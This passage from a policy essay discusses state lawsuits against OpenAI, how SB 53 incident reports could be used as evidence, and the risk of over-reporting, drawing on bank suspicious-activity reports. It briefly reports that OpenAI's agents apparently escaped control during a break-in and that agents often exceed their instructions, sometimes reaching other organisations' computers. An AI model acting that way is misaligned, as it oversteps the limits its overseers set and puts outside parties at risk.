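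Fifteen other states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama has sent a subpoena. Florida had sued the company over ChatGPT in June, before the break-in, alleging that it ignored internal and external safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

### When a disclosure becomes evidence

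The most striking number in California's case came from OpenAI. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, which the public knows about mainly from OpenAI's technical report. Bonta noted that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him argue that it could have foreseen one.

A rival's lawyers will notice that a company that never counted its losses of control would have no such number to hand over. This is the same problem as in the 2% risk example, where a company did better by not testing. California's subpoena power helps a little because a company can't legally hide records it already has, but a subpoena can't obtain findings from an investigation the company never did.

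However, barring anyone from using a company's disclosures against it would be worse. A developer could publish a frank report the day after a disaster, and the victims could not use it as evidence. OpenAI's openness also seems to have had limits. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

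Under American law, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a plane crash as evidence in a suit for damages, but lawyers can still prove the same facts from witnesses and records. Courts also generally don't accept a later safety repair as proof that the earlier design was careless. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but has no rule against using them in court. A rule like the one for plane crashes could protect reports that a developer files on time, while leaving the company liable for what it did. This would protect developers less than the FAA's promise of no penalty, but such a promise would be hard to defend after a break-in at another company.

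### When nobody can read all the reports

Lawmakers could respond to the gaps in these laws by making developers report far more, but banking shows that this could lead to many needless reports. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. Banks and other financial businesses with the same duty, such as casinos and money transmitters, filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks report when in doubt because they can face a huge fine for failing to report a criminal, while a needless report takes only some paperwork and the law protects them if the customer sues.

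The economist Előd Takáts modelled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, the government relies on banks to tell it which transactions deserve investigation. If the fine for missing a criminal is too low, banks don't bother to look. If it is too high, they report transactions they hardly suspect, and the government can't tell these from the serious ones. A bank that reports every transaction gives the government as little information as one that reports none.

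When a bank reports more transactions, investigators can find fewer criminal ones. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are criminal, and investigators have time to check 200. If the bank reports its 200 most suspicious transactions, and 60 of these are criminal, the investigators will find 60. If fear of a fine makes the bank report 2,000, its reports will include 90 of the criminal ones, but investigators who pick 200 at random will find about nine.

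Takáts argued that the American evidence fitted his model because higher fines had led to more reports but fewer prosecutions. He proposed lower fines and a small fee for each report, so that banks would think before filing.

For now, AI developers probably have the opposite problem and report too little, because the states define incidents narrowly, their fines are small for these companies, and a report may help a state sue. The risk of a lawsuit discourages reporting, as Takáts's fee does, but it is greatest for the most serious incidents, which the government most needs to hear about. The fee should fall on trivial reports instead.

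If a law made developers report every time an agent exceeded its instructions, the number of reports could quickly become unmanageable, because agents do this often and models could write reports as quickly as the failures occurred. A better law would require simple counts of minor failures and detailed reports of the few serious ones, such as an agent reaching another organisation's computers.

Someone would still have to act on those few reports. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, to review each incident report, but doesn't require it to investigate, reply or warn anyone. The bank regulator that received reports of JPMorgan's limit breaches in 2012 had far more expertise and power than this office, and it didn't ask any questions about them.
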